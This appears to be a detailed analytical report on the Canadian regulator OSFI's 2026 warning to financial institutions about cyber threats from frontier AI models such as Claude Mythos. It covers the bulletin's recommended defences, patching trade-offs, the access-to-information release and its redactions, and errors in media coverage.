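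On both readings, Mythos is an example of a more general problem. In the visible text, OSFI did not report that anyone had used the model to attack a bank, which fits what officials had said about the 10 April meeting. It also did not tell institutions to avoid Anthropic's products, though a reader who saw only the headline about the "Cyber Risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos" could easily have thought OSFI had warned banks against using the model.

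In the second sentence, OSFI described "this bulletin" as "grounded in our existing guidance" and offering "sound practices that institutions can adopt", which were meant to help them identify, mitigate and respond to risks more quickly and effectively. The word "can" fits OSFI's technology risk bulletins, which are optional. The reference to existing guidance is consistent with OSFI's statement on 10 April that it planned no short-term changes to its guidelines.

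Balu paraphrased OSFI as saying that the technology could increase cyber threats and leave less time to "identify and fix vulnerabilities". This is a reasonable summary, but neither sentence quoted from the email mentions vulnerabilities or fixing them. Balu may have been explaining those sentences for a general audience or drawing on another part of the email. The suggestion that OSFI's acknowledgement could lead institutions to invest more in protecting clients also appears to be the reporter's own, since the quoted text doesn't mention investment.

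The Next Web gave more weight to OSFI naming a product at all, which it says regulators rarely do. It contrasted this with OSFI's claim to be neutral about technology, which it said came "in a document that names a specific technology from a specific company twice". The Next Web seems to have treated two documents as one. OSFI claimed to be neutral in July, in a reply to questions from Reuters, and the quoted part of the April email names Mythos once.

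The email's use of the name is also less surprising because the governor of the central bank and the finance minister had both discussed Mythos by name in public by the end of April. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security used it as an example in its guidance on frontier AI, which OSFI lists among the April bulletin's related links. Leaving the name out would have made the email harder to understand and no more neutral.

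### Whether "this bulletin" is the April bulletin

OSFI's website has a technology risk bulletin on frontier AI with the date "April 2026" and no day. This is very probably the bulletin that OSFI meant in the email. The wording is close:

| | Email of 29 April | Bulletin on OSFI's website |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | AI models "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation" | AI advances "significantly compress the timeframe to respond to risks" |
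| Example | "Anthropic Claude Mythos" | "Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview" |
| Basis | "our existing guidance" | Guidelines B-13, E-21 and B-10 |
| What it offers | "sound practices that institutions can adopt" | "relevant sound practices" |

The first row is the strongest evidence. Two people writing separately about AI and cyber risk might well both say that banks have less time, but they would be less likely to both write "significantly compress the timeframe" and give Mythos as the example. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because OSFI uses "sound practices" to describe its technology risk bulletins in general.

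The bulletin's structure also fits the email, in which OSFI wrote of identification, mitigation and response. One section of the bulletin covers identifying threats and defending against them under time pressure, and another covers detecting and responding to them.

OSFI's later bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives some further support. It says that "earlier this year" OSFI "raised awareness of risks associated with frontier AI models", which is almost exactly the stated aim of the April bulletin. The later bulletin is dated July 2026, so it cannot be the one in the email. Reuters mentioned only the July bulletin by subject, so a reader could assume that OSFI had finally published what it sent in April.

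This is not certain, because the second sentence that Reuters quoted does not appear in the website version, and the first appears only in altered form. OSFI may have written a short covering message and attached the bulletin, or put an early version in the email and edited it before posting. In the second case, the institutions might have received advice that the public version lacks, or the public version might contain advice that they did not receive. Comparing the email with the public version would settle the question, but the redactions make that impossible.

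If the documents are the same, the public can read much more of OSFI's advice than the July coverage implied. The Next Web wrote that what OSFI "actually recommended remains partly hidden". The redacted email may well contain something extra, but the website version gives the recommendations in detail.

### When the bulletin became public

OSFI almost certainly wrote the bulletin in April. It is dated April, and the latest related documents it lists are three from that month: the Cyber Centre's guidance, the AI Security Institute's first evaluation of Mythos Preview, and an advisory from an industry body through which financial companies share information about threats. But the evidence for when the bulletin went online is thin.

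BLG's monthly lists give a weak reason to think that OSFI did not announce the bulletin publicly at the time. The bulletin is missing from both the April list and the May list, which has six OSFI items, all consultations dated 21 May. BLG also lists items that are not binding rules. Its April list includes OSFI's risk outlook and a Bank of Canada email reminding payment companies about their annual reports, so a public bulletin on a subject that had been in the news for weeks would seem to belong there. But BLG says that it skips purely technical changes, and it may have considered the bulletin one of these or missed it.

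Another law firm, McCarthy Tétrault, wrote that OSFI published guidance on frontier AI in May 2026, but the date is unreliable. The firm gave the document number as ITSAP.10.050, which belongs to the Cyber Centre's guidance, and OSFI lists that guidance as an April publication. The firm seems to have confused the two documents, so its "May" could refer to either of them or be a mistake.

The July press coverage is weak evidence that OSFI posted the bulletin late or quietly. Neither Reuters nor The Next Web mentioned that a bulletin on frontier AI, dated April, was on OSFI's website. The redactions would also suggest this if they covered the bulletin's text, since there would be little sense in blacking out advice that anyone could read online, but they may have covered something else.

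The posting date therefore remains unknown. It makes little difference to the executives who received the email, but it matters for the software suppliers and smaller financial companies that may not have been on OSFI's mailing list. If OSFI posted the bulletin in the summer rather than in April, they had to do without it for weeks or months while the agency was telling others that time was short.

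## What the April bulletin advises banks to do

The April bulletin has four parts, on governance, defence, detection and response, and resilience. In each part OSFI describes a problem, points to principles in its guidelines and lists measures that institutions might take, 17 in total.

OSFI's wording varies in strength. It uses "we expect" only once, when it asks institutions to make sure their governance covers emerging threats and technologies. It says twice that institutions "should" examine whether their key controls still work well enough and fast enough. It lists all 17 measures under the words "can consider". Under this wording, a bank should check whether its patching can keep up with attackers who use AI, but can choose its own remedy.

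OSFI uses "we expect" once in the bulletin, in a sentence that ties the expectation to principles in Guidelines B-13 and E-21. It was repeating something it already expected, so the phrase need not contradict OSFI's statement that its technology risk bulletins are not regulatory expectations.

### Governance

OSFI worries that AI may change threats faster than a bank's committees can respond. It has two kinds of AI in mind: the attackers' and the bank's own, which may act at machine speed with little human oversight. (OSFI gave the second subject a separate bulletin in July.)

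OSFI bases this expectation on Principles 1 and 2 of B-13 and Principle 1 of E-21. Under B-13, senior management should make senior officers responsible for technology and cyber risk, give them adequate resources, and keep a plan that has measurable goals and changes as threats do. E-21 makes senior management accountable for operational resilience. OSFI did not cite Principle 3 of B-13, under which it asks institutions to consider the "unique risks posed by emerging threats and technologies", although that wording is very close to the bulletin's.

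The most useful of the three governance measures is probably to tell boards and senior management promptly how faster attacks could affect the bank's defences and ability to recover. A board may have accepted monthly patching when attackers needed weeks to build an exploit. The security chief may know that attackers now need less time, but is unlikely to get more testers, or more downtime for payment systems, without support from the board or senior management.

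The other two measures are to add AI to the bank's existing risk assessments and to set rules on who may use AI and what it may do without a person's approval. OSFI wants those rules to cover suppliers' systems too.

### Defence under shorter timelines

OSFI warns that attackers with frontier AI could hit many institutions at nearly the same time if those institutions rely on periodic scans and fixed patching cycles. It doesn't explain why, but presumably the reason is that banks buy much of the same software, so if they all patch once a month, they all leave the same new flaw open for weeks. This part of the bulletin refers to B-13 principles 5 (inventories), 9 (patching), 14 (finding weaknesses) and 15 (layered defences).

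The bulletin mainly advises banks to test and install suppliers' patches faster, more often and in larger numbers. A worked example with hypothetical numbers gives an idea of how much this could help.

Suppose a bank gathers all newly released patches every 30 days, tests them for 5 days and then installs them. A software maker may disclose a flaw and release its patch at any point in the cycle, so on average the patch waits 15 days before testing starts and the flaw stays open for 20 days. If the bank moves to a 7-day cycle and 1 day of testing, the average time a flaw stays open falls to 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 days.

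If attackers have a working exploit one day after disclosure, the bank is exposed from then until it patches, which is 19 days on the old schedule and 3.5 on the new one. The table also shows a middle option, in which the bank patches weekly but keeps its five days of testing, and an earlier period when attackers needed three weeks to produce an exploit.

| | 30-day cycle, 5 days of testing | 7-day cycle, 5 days of testing | 7-day cycle, 1 day of testing |
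|---|---|---|---|
| Average time a flaw stays open | 20 days | 8.5 days | 4.5 days |
| Average exposure if an exploit takes 1 day | 19 days | 7.5 days | 3.5 days |
| Longest exposure if an exploit takes 1 day | 34 days | 11 days | 7 days |
| Average exposure if an exploit takes 21 days | 3.3 days | none | none |

Monthly patching was tolerable when exploits took three weeks to appear, because a bank would have repaired about half of all flaws before an exploit existed.

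Most of the improvement comes from patching more often. Moving to a weekly cycle with the same tests cuts the average exposure by 11.5 days, and shortening the tests cuts it by only another 4. A bank worried about bad patches could therefore get most of the benefit without testing any less, if it has enough staff to run five days of tests every week.

The one-day assumption may be too generous to the bank for the worst flaws. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, which means that attackers often start before there is a patch. If they start a week before the patch in the example, even the faster bank is exposed for 11.5 days on average, including seven that no patching schedule can remove.

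Most flaws are never attacked, so one day is much too pessimistic for them. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that attackers exploited 0.8% of disclosed flaws in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. Rapid7, which sells security products, also reports that the median time for a flaw to reach the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5. Speed therefore matters a great deal for a small number of patches, but a bank can't reliably tell in advance which ones.

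OSFI suggests three other defensive measures:

- **An up-to-date inventory of technology.** When a supplier announces a flaw, the bank needs to look up which of its machines run the affected software. Without a good list, it may spend the first days after a warning searching for them. OSFI pairs the inventory with a process for keeping technology current.
- **Phishing-resistant login.** Ordinary two-step login often relies on a code that the user types in. A fake website can collect the code and pass it to the real one within seconds. Phishing-resistant methods, such as security keys, tie the login to the genuine site's address, so the fake site gets nothing it can use. OSFI also suggests cryptographic checks on internal messages, which let an employee confirm that an urgent request from the finance chief did not come from an AI imitating the finance chief.
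- **Compensating controls when the bank cannot patch immediately.** The main one is segmentation, which divides a network into zones and restricts traffic between them. An attacker who breaks into a branch's printer should not be able to reach the payment system from there. Segmentation makes chaining harder because each barrier calls for another flaw or another stolen password.

### Detection and response

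Some attackers will get in anyway, and in the third part OSFI is concerned that a bank may notice too late. It warns of a "widening capability gap" between attackers who adopt frontier AI and institutions that do not use AI for defence. The relevant principles in B-13 are 16, on continuous detection, and 17, on responding to, containing and recovering from incidents.

OSFI suggests that banks use AI tools that detect unusual behaviour. Traditional security software compares files and traffic with a list of known attacks, so it can easily miss an exploit that an AI model has just written. Behaviour-based tools learn what is normal and flag departures from it, such as a payroll server that starts copying customer records. They also raise false alarms, because employees sometimes do unusual things too. OSFI therefore suggests also using AI to sort and rank the alerts, and connecting it to the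 central systems where banks already collect security logs.

This advice is in tension with OSFI's request for human oversight of high-impact decisions. If an attack moves through a network in minutes, waiting for a manager's approval may cancel the benefit of detecting it quickly. But an automated system that wrongly cuts off a payment server causes the kind of outage the bank was trying to avoid. OSFI asks for "appropriate" oversight but does not specify which decisions need a person's approval.

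The *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026) from FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing body, offers a more practical answer. It recommends that people decide in advance which conditions should trigger automatic containment, such as isolating a machine or cancelling a stolen password, so that they make the judgement before an attack, when they have time.

OSFI also advises institutions to test their controls against AI-enabled attacks, for example by hiring people to attack the bank with the same kinds of tools. This may be the best way for a bank to answer OSFI's "should" questions. The AI Security Institute's simulated company network had no defenders, so a bank can learn little from the results about whether its own security team would spot an intruder in time.

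### Resilience under constant change

In the fourth part OSFI turns to the side effects of its own advice, above all the outages that frequent patching can cause.

The illustrative bank made 12 releases a year on the old schedule. If each release has a 1% chance of causing an outage, the bank should expect 0.12 outages a year, or about one every eight years. With 52 releases a year, it should expect 0.52, or about one every two years. The faster schedule cuts exposure to each flaw by more than 80% but makes outages more than four times as common.

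The 1% failure rate is an assumption, and the rate could rise or fall after the change. Weekly releases contain fewer patches, so staff can more easily test them and find the faulty one when something breaks. But one day of testing will miss faults that five days would have caught. To keep outages at the old level, the bank would have to cut the failure rate to about 0.23% per release.

It may be easier to make each failure less serious. If staff can undo a bad patch in ten minutes at night, the bank can probably tolerate one every two years. OSFI already asks institutions in E-21 to test significant changes before introducing them and to have tested contingency plans in case a change fails. It defines tolerance for disruption partly by the length of an outage and its effect on customers, so a bank could have more outages and still stay within its tolerance.

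In the bulletin, OSFI advises banks to "streamline" change management and testing. It does not explain how to reconcile this with the controls on changes in Principle 8 of B-13, which it does not cite here. Automation could speed up most of those checks and approvals without removing them. A bank could also use its emergency procedure, but such procedures work badly when used every week.

Some of the other measures in this part limit the damage when a patch or defence fails. OSFI suggests a "zero-trust" approach, which checks every request for access, even from users and programs already inside the network. The protection therefore does not depend on every machine being fully patched. OSFI also wants institutions to test backups and recovery under realistic scenarios. A backup that nobody has tried to restore may be incomplete, or the attackers may have reached it too.

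OSFI cites Principle 6 of E-21 for this part, under which institutions identify their critical operations and map the people, systems and suppliers each one depends on. Many banks may not have finished that work by April 2026, because the guideline's phase-in period had four months left. OSFI gave them until 1 September 2027 to finish scenario tests of all critical operations.

OSFI suggests that banks monitor whether their suppliers can keep services running while fixing their own flaws faster, and refers to Principle 9 of B-10. Under that principle, contracts should require suppliers to test their continuity plans, tell the bank the results and fix serious weaknesses. The bank should also have a contingency plan for critical suppliers. OSFI recognises in B-10 that banks cannot negotiate every contract, and points them to backups and workarounds when a supplier offers only standard terms.

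### What happens to a bank that ignores the advice

No penalty attaches to ignoring the bulletin itself. However, several of the "can consider" measures repeat things that OSFI already expects under B-13:

| Measure in the bulletin | What OSFI already expects under B-13 | What the bulletin adds |
|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Patches at the earliest opportunity, on timelines the bank sets | Higher frequency and scale |
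| Technology inventory | A current inventory, with upgrades before support ends | Very little |
| Phishing-resistant login | Multi-factor login, especially for outside access and powerful accounts | The phishing-resistant kind, and verified internal messages |
| Compensating controls | Controls for cases where no fix is available | Use when a fix exists but the bank cannot install it immediately |
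| AI-assisted detection | Behaviour-based detection where feasible | The use of AI |

The words "can consider" would not excuse a bank that has no proper inventory, because it would already be falling short of Principle 5. A bank could much more easily defend a decision not to buy AI detection tools, as long as its existing tools worked.

The bulletin may also trigger existing expectations. Under E-21, institutions should test critical operations more often, and outside the regular cycle, when the risk environment changes significantly. OSFI calls frontier AI "a transformation to the threat environment", so a bank that kept to its old testing schedule after reading the bulletin would have to explain why.

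OSFI's *Guide to Intervention for Federally Regulated Deposit-Taking Institutions (DTI)* describes what can happen when a bank does not fix its weaknesses. Supervisors usually begin with a letter of findings and recommendations. OSFI expects a detailed action plan in reply, tracks the bank's progress and sets timelines for the more serious issues.

If that fails, OSFI can worsen the bank's overall risk rating, which runs from 1 to 8. Ratings of 1 to 4 count as normal. At 5, the bank enters the first of four formal stages of intervention, pays a surcharge and faces closer supervision. Two of the reasons OSFI gives as examples could apply here: a bank cannot keep critical operations going through a disruption, or it cannot show adequate policies against security threats and does not fix them in time. At this stage OSFI would typically still rely on persuasion, though it can use its legal powers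 whenever it judges them necessary. Its communications with the bank are confidential, so the public might never learn that a bank had received such a letter about patching.

Fines are a more remote possibility. According to OSFI's *Guide to Administrative Monetary Penalties*, the Superintendent can fine an institution only for breaking listed provisions of the financial statutes, so slow patching would not be enough by itself. But in judging how negligent a violation was, OSFI may take into account that the institution failed to consider "any relevant instrument issued by OSFI". The guide does not say whether a technology risk bulletin counts. A cautious compliance officer would assume it does, and would at least record which measures the bank considered and why it rejected any of them.

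### Blunter advice from two other bodies

OSFI's related links include two April documents with more specific advice. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidance on frontier AI (ITSAP.10.050) is for organisations of every kind, and the FS-ISAC advisory of 19 April is for financial companies. The published copy of the advisory carries a stray internal label from TD, one of Canada's six largest banks, which suggests that someone there had handled the file.

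| | OSFI | Cyber Centre | FS-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of patching | "Increased frequency and scale" | Consider a daily check | Days, not weeks |
| Testing of patches | Rapid testing | Shorter testing, with more tolerance of risk | Automated tests of every change |
| Old software | A process for keeping technology current | Remove unsupported products | No more than two major versions behind |
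| Compensating controls | Use them when immediate patching is not feasible | Segment networks, especially around the most valuable systems | Do not assume they suffice where a patch exists |

OSFI's advice on login is so similar to the Cyber Centre's that OSFI probably drew on its text. Both recommend phishing-resistant login together with cryptographic checks on internal messages to defend against AI-driven deception. The Cyber Centre recommends this login for all accounts, but OSFI's bulletin doesn't specify all accounts.

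OSFI and the Cyber Centre differ most on testing. The Cyber Centre recommends that organisations accept more risk from patches, test them for less time and schedule more outage windows. OSFI asks for faster testing but never tells banks to accept more risk from it. That is understandable, since a regulator responsible for banks' stability would find it awkward to recommend more outages. Still, the worked example suggests that the trade-off between speed and risk is real, and the Cyber Centre is more candid about it.

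The Cyber Centre also tells organisations to assume that AI-driven attacks may get past preventive defences and outpace suppliers' patches. It says operators of critical infrastructure may need to run for long periods disconnected from outside networks. OSFI does not mention this possibility, perhaps because a bank can do little of its normal business without access to the payment system.

FS-ISAC's advice is the most demanding of the three. It tells companies to assume that attackers are exploiting every vulnerability, or soon will be. On Rapid7's figures, that assumption would be wrong more than 99% of the time. FS-ISAC argues that past figures reflect attackers who had to choose where to focus their effort, and that AI removes this limit. It is too early to know whether that is right. If it is wrong, banks will have accepted extra outages to rush out thousands of patches for flaws that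 nobody was going to exploit.

Its other advice is easier to accept. Companies should patch internet-facing systems before internal ones, clear their backlog of old flaws before launching new products, and join suppliers' programmes that offer early access to fixes. In the worked example, a bank that received a patch a week before its public release could finish testing it by the release date. FS-ISAC also wants companies to delay adopting new open-source software, so that others have time to find its flaws. This is compatible with fast patching, because a patch fixes a known flaw, while new software may introduce unknown ones.

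FS-ISAC and OSFI disagree less about compensating controls than they might appear to in the table. OSFI suggests using these controls until a bank can patch, while FS-ISAC objects to banks that use them to justify leaving a patch uninstalled for years.

### What OSFI left out

OSFI gives no deadlines in days for any of its measures, which has some advantages. A three-day limit might be too slow for a public website and too fast to be safe for the system that holds customers' balances. Numbers also go out of date. FS-ISAC's *Updated Sector Risk Advisory*, issued after the April version, changed "days, not weeks" to hours or days and reduced the limit on old software from two major versions behind to one.

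The disadvantage is that almost any improvement fits OSFI's advice. A bank that shortened its patching cycle from 30 days to 28 could say it had accelerated its patching. Under B-13, banks set their own timelines and report on backlogs and exceptions, so OSFI's supervisors can challenge a bank by asking why it chose its timeline. But the bulletin contains no figure that either side could cite.

More surprisingly, OSFI does not explicitly suggest using AI to find flaws in a bank's own software. It recommends AI for detecting attacks, responding to them and testing controls, and it discusses patches from vendors. But banks also write a lot of code themselves, which they have to patch on their own. FS-ISAC recommends that developers use AI to find and fix flaws before their code goes into service. OSFI may have left this out because it was unclear which Canadian banks could get the strongest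 models, although FS-ISAC's advice was to use whatever models were available.

OSFI also does not ask institutions to reply, assess themselves against the measures or report back by a certain date. It does not remind them to report cyber incidents either, although it has a separate advisory on incident reporting and was warning of attacks on several institutions at once.

OSFI does not rank the 17 measures. A large bank can start on most of them at once, but a small trust company probably has to choose where to start. FS-ISAC's instruction to begin with known flaws in internet-facing systems would be more useful to the smaller company than most of the bulletin.

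## How the email became public in July

For almost eleven weeks, the April email seems to have stayed with the officials who wrote it and the executives who received it. Reuters then got a copy through an access-to-information request, which almost any Canadian can file for five dollars.

### How an access-to-information request works

The Government of Canada's *Access to Information Act* (1985) gives citizens and permanent residents a right to see records that federal bodies hold, and the cabinet can extend that right to others. The requester writes to the body and describes the record well enough for an experienced employee to find it. The body has 30 days to reply but can take longer if, for example, it needs to consult another department.

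OSFI gets few of these requests. Its *2024-2025 Annual Report to Parliament* (2025) counts 32 in the year to March 2025, 12 of them from the media. A small team collects the records and recommends what to withhold. The responsible part of OSFI then checks the package before a senior official approves it, so OSFI's technology risk staff probably had a say in what Reuters could read.

Reuters has not reported the date or wording of its request. It presumably filed after 29 April and had the records before it sent OSFI questions in the week of 6 July, so OSFI took about ten weeks at most. That is fairly quick, given that five of the 18 requests OSFI answered with a partial release in 2024–25 took more than 120 days. Reuters refers to "documents" but quotes only the email, so OSFI may have released more than the public has seen.

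### What the redactions could cover

OSFI routinely redacts the records it releases, so the redactions are little evidence that this email was unusually sensitive. OSFI closed 31 requests in 2024–25 and did not release everything in response to any of them. It released part of the records in 18 cases and withheld them completely in 5. The other 8 requests ended without a decision on withholding, mostly because the requester gave up or OSFI had no such records.

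Section 25 of the Government of Canada's *Access to Information Act* required OSFI to release any part of the email that it could reasonably separate from the protected parts. A plain-language guide to the Act explains that this rule applies sentence by sentence. OSFI must have concluded that the sentences Reuters quoted were harmless and that another part of the email was not, or at least that the law allowed it to withhold that part.

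Reuters wrote only that OSFI had made the redactions under "some sections" of the Act. Section 10 of the Act requires a body that refuses access to tell the requester which provision it relied on, so Reuters presumably knows. Everyone else has to guess. These are some of the possibilities, with the number of requests in which OSFI used each provision in 2024–25:

| Section | What it protects | What it might have covered in the email | Requests |
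|---|---|---|---|
| 13(1)(a) | Information from a foreign government, given in confidence | Something American or British officials had told OSFI | 2 |
| 16(1)(c) | Law enforcement and lawful investigations | How OSFI planned to check on institutions | 19 |
| 16(2) | Information that could help someone commit an offence | Weaknesses in banks' systems, or how banks protect them | 6 |
| 19(1) | Personal information | Names and contact details of recipients | 17 |
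| 20(1)(b) | Confidential business or technical information from a company | Something a bank or Anthropic had told OSFI | 19 |
| 21(1)(b) | Officials' consultations and deliberations | Discussions behind the warning | 19 |
| 26 | Material that the government will publish within 90 days of the request | The text of the bulletin | 0 |

Section 16(2) of the Act fits the subject best because it mentions the vulnerability of computer systems and the methods used to protect them. But it covers only information that could reasonably be expected to facilitate an offence, and telling banks to patch faster doesn't help a criminal. If OSFI relied on this provision, either the email was more specific than the April bulletin or OSFI interpreted the provision broadly.

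The personal information exemption is quite a likely candidate, though it would cover little beyond names and addresses. Section 21 of the Act, which exists so that officials can speak freely before a decision, fits poorly because OSFI had already made its decision and sent the result to the industry. The Act also allows OSFI to withhold some information about planned changes to the conditions in which financial institutions operate, but OSFI had said in April that it planned no short-term changes to its guidelines.

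The last row is relevant to when OSFI posted the April bulletin. If OSFI intended to publish the bulletin soon, it could have withheld the text on that ground alone. If the bulletin was already online, the Act's access rules did not apply to it, because they exclude published material. OSFI used that exclusion in four cases in 2024–25. Redactions over the bulletin's text would therefore be possible whether or not it was already online, which makes them even weaker evidence of the posting date than they first appear.

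OSFI also has its own confidentiality rules, but they probably did not matter much. Section 22 of the OSFI Act protects information that the Superintendent obtains about an institution's business, and anything prepared from it. This would not cover a general warning about an AI model, though it might cover a sentence such as "our reviews found that most banks take three weeks to patch".

Even then, section 22 would not have been enough to justify a redaction. The right of access applies "notwithstanding any other Act of Parliament", with an exception for secrecy rules in listed laws. The version of the Government of Canada's *Access to Information Act* (2026) in force from late March to mid-June lists about 70 laws, including the deposit insurer's statute but not the OSFI Act or the Bank Act. OSFI would have needed a ground in the Access to Information Act itself, most obviously the protection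 for companies' confidential information.

The Government of Canada's *Supervisory Information (Banks) Regulations* (2001) separately forbid a bank to reveal its OSFI rating, its stage of intervention, the recommendations from a supervisory review, or letters about those recommendations. An identical email to a whole industry does not seem to fall into any of these categories, so the regulations apparently left banks free to publish the warning, though a bank has little to gain from publicising its regulator's worries.

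Reuters could complain about the redactions to the Information Commissioner, who investigates refusals, within 60 days of receiving the records. There is no public sign that it did. Anyone else could informally ask OSFI for a copy of what it gave Reuters. In 2024–25, OSFI closed 39 informal requests by providing pages it had already released, usually within about two weeks. The copy would have the same redactions, but it would show how much of the email they cover, which Reuters did not report.

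### The week of 13 July

Reuters sent its questions to OSFI in the week before the story. On Monday 13 July, OSFI posted its bulletin on institutions' own use of generative and agentic AI, and Reuters published its report the same day. The Next Web wrote that "the sequencing is not subtle", implying that the questions prompted the bulletin.

They may well have affected the date of the July bulletin, but they are unlikely to have caused OSFI to write it. The bulletin gives advice in six areas and ties it to the relevant principles in three guidelines, which would be a lot for a government agency to draft and approve in a week. Its subject is also wrong for the purpose. To limit the damage from a story about a secret warning on Mythos, an agency would do better to publish the warning or point reporters to the April bulletin. OSFI seems more likely to have had the July bulletin nearly ready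 and released it on schedule or a little early.

Three days later, OSFI introduced a new confidentiality label, "Protected B-Financial" or PB-FIN, for highly sensitive financial and supervisory information. OSFI emails and documents may carry the label from 16 July. Recipients must limit access to people who need the information for their work, and may not share it without OSFI's written consent. They must also consult OSFI about which access-to-information exemptions apply, which matters mainly to other federal bodies that hold OSFI's documents.

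No published source links the label to the Reuters story, though the timing looks suspicious. OSFI describes the label as part of its commitment to follow government policy on sensitive information. Creating a new category of protected document also normally takes longer than three days.

The PB-FIN label would probably not have kept the April email from Reuters. OSFI would still have needed an exemption in the Access to Information Act for each passage it withheld. OSFI says PB-FIN information is subject to confidentiality obligations under the OSFI Act, and a general warning to the industry is unlikely to be. The label is more likely to discourage bank employees from forwarding documents to journalists, but Reuters did not need a leak to get the email.

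### Was the warning "technology-neutral"?

OSFI told Reuters by email that its approach to new technology, including Mythos, was "technology-neutral" and centred on risk. It said it focused on how institutions "govern and manage the risks associated with its use" rather than on the technology itself.

The first of these claims is fairly accurate. Regulators who call a rule technology-neutral usually mean that it places the same requirements on an institution whatever tools are involved. The April bulletin meets that standard. OSFI names Claude Mythos Preview once in the main text, as an example, and none of the 17 measures depends on which company made the attacker's model.

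The claim about use is harder to reconcile with the April bulletin. OSFI seems to be referring to the risks an institution takes on when it uses AI. That describes the July bulletin well, but the April bulletin is mainly about attackers using AI against banks. By a rough count, 5 of its 17 measures concern the bank's own AI, and 2 of those recommend using it for defence. The other 12, such as faster patches and better backups, would make sense even for a bank that didn't use AI.

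"Its use" could also include use by criminals, which would make the statement accurate. But someone who had read only the Reuters story had no reason to take it that way, especially since a new bulletin on banks' own AI appeared the same day. OSFI's reply made the April warning sound like advice on adopting AI responsibly, when it was closer to advice on defending against other people's use of AI.

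### The argument over naming a product

A regulator that names "Claude Mythos Preview" gives a busy executive much more to act on than one that writes about "emerging technologies", because the name refers to a particular model with an announcement date and published tests. Kutler and Weldon (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos*, call its introduction "no ordinary software release". A security chief could read Anthropic's technical report and ask how the bank would have coped with the attacks it describes. The board had probably seen the headlines and would know what the security chief was talking about.

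Naming the model also lets outsiders correct OSFI. They can compare its claim that Mythos Preview worked "at machine speed" with the test results and find the phrase a bit strong, which they couldn't have done if OSFI had made the same claim about "advanced capabilities". OSFI revealed nothing by using the name, because ministers were already using it in public and it was already in a report on AI in finance that Global News covered in April.

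However, a warning that names one model dates quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks, and a bank that had organised its response around one product would have prepared for the wrong thing. McCarthy Tétrault points out that last year's best models remain powerful after newer ones overtake them, so good governance cannot focus only on the latest releases. Because Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos in April, an executive who thought of the problem as "the Mythos risk" might also have concluded that it could wait until the restriction ended.

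A bank regulator that repeats Anthropic's claims about its model should avoid helping or hurting the company by accident. Customers may take the warning as an endorsement of the model's power, even if the regulator has tested nothing itself. Or they may hold it against Anthropic, which had been unusually open about the danger by the industry's standards.

OSFI was probably right to name Mythos, because it presented the model as an example of a larger problem. The name brought that problem to people's attention, and the advice did not depend on the name. Naming a model would be harder to justify in a standing guideline, which has to last for years. OSFI seems to have made a similar distinction, since the July bulletin on AI in general names no model.

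### The argument over warning banks privately

OSFI wrote to bank executives on 29 April instead of issuing a press release. The message went directly to the people who could change a patching schedule, and it was less likely to frighten customers. A headline such as "Regulator says AI may outrun banks' cyber defences" could alarm someone with savings in a small bank, and worried depositors can harm a bank even when its computers are fine.

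Privacy also allows a regulator to be specific. If OSFI knew that many banks relied on the same badly maintained product, it could warn them confidentially without giving attackers a target, as a public warning would. Banks may also tell OSFI more about their weaknesses if they trust it to keep the details confidential, and OSFI needs that information to notice when several banks have the same problem.

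Banks can't fix most of the flaws themselves, because the patches have to come from the companies that supply their cloud services and software. According to an IMF note, AI increases systemic risk particularly through shared infrastructure and common service providers. There is no indication that OSFI wrote to these suppliers, and it doesn't supervise the many credit unions that answer to provincial regulators. A private warning to banks and insurers therefore misses some of the organisations that most need to act quickly, unless the recipients pass it on.

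There is also a democratic objection, since the stated purpose of the Access to Information Act is to strengthen the accountability of federal institutions and enable public debate about them. Nobody outside the industry could judge whether OSFI had warned the banks early or clearly enough until Reuters obtained the email, and the public can still judge only part of the warning.

The redactions in the released copy made it easy to imagine that OSFI knew something frightening, though they may have hidden only a list of names.

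Whether the email should have been private depends on what was in it. There is a strong case for keeping details of particular weaknesses private, but only a weak one for withholding general advice such as the April bulletin's. A criminal learns nothing from reading that banks should test their backups, and a supplier might learn something useful. It would be sensible to publish the advice on the day the email goes out and keep only the details confidential. OSFI may have done this, but nobody can tell without knowing when it posted the bulletin.

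### Mistakes in the coverage

The most serious error is in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The summary in *Canadian Regulator Warns Banks of AI-Driven Cyber Threats and Phishing Attacks*, labelled "AI generated", describes attackers using "Claude's Mythos persona" to write convincing emails, and losses to Canadian banks in the tens of millions of dollars. The Reuters report mentions no phishing attacks or losses, and Mythos is a model, not a persona.

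Another AI-generated passage further down the same page contradicts the summary. It says that the monitor classed the event as a hazard and not an incident, in part because "no actual cyberattack or harm has been reported". The classification is correct, so the entry will not mislead anyone who only counts incidents in the database, but anyone who quotes the summary will be misled. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, but readers are likely to trust a page with the OECD's name on it more than an anonymous blog.

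The Next Web's statement that OSFI's recommendations remained partly hidden is a smaller mistake. It was correct when published on 13 July if OSFI had not yet posted the April bulletin.

McCarthy Tétrault mistook the Cyber Centre's guidance, ITSAP.10.050, for an OSFI document. This error could have more practical consequences, because banks' lawyers and compliance staff are the most likely readers of the firm's post. They could conclude that OSFI had told banks to accept more risk from lightly tested patches, advice that came from the Cyber Centre and that OSFI avoided giving. The firm also recommends that institutions read that guidance and the July bulletin. A bank that read only those two would miss the April bulletin, the only document in which OSFI explained what to do about models like Mythos.

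## OSFI's next steps: the July bulletin, the October outlook and a proposed safety code

Between July and October 2026, OSFI moved from optional advice about AI towards minimum standards. It posted a second bulletin on 13 July, the day Reuters reported on the April email. On 7 October its head said the agency was considering an AI "safety code" for financial institutions, and the next day it published a risk update centred on frontier AI. None of this appears to have created a new obligation for banks by early December.

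### The July bulletin

OSFI's July bulletin covers the AI that institutions use themselves, whereas the April bulletin was mainly about attackers who use AI. The July bulletin addresses generative AI, which produces content such as text or code, and agentic AI, which can also reason and act on its own. If a generative system makes something up when reading a loan file, the employee who receives the answer may catch the error. An agent that makes the same error could go on to reject the application and write to the customer.

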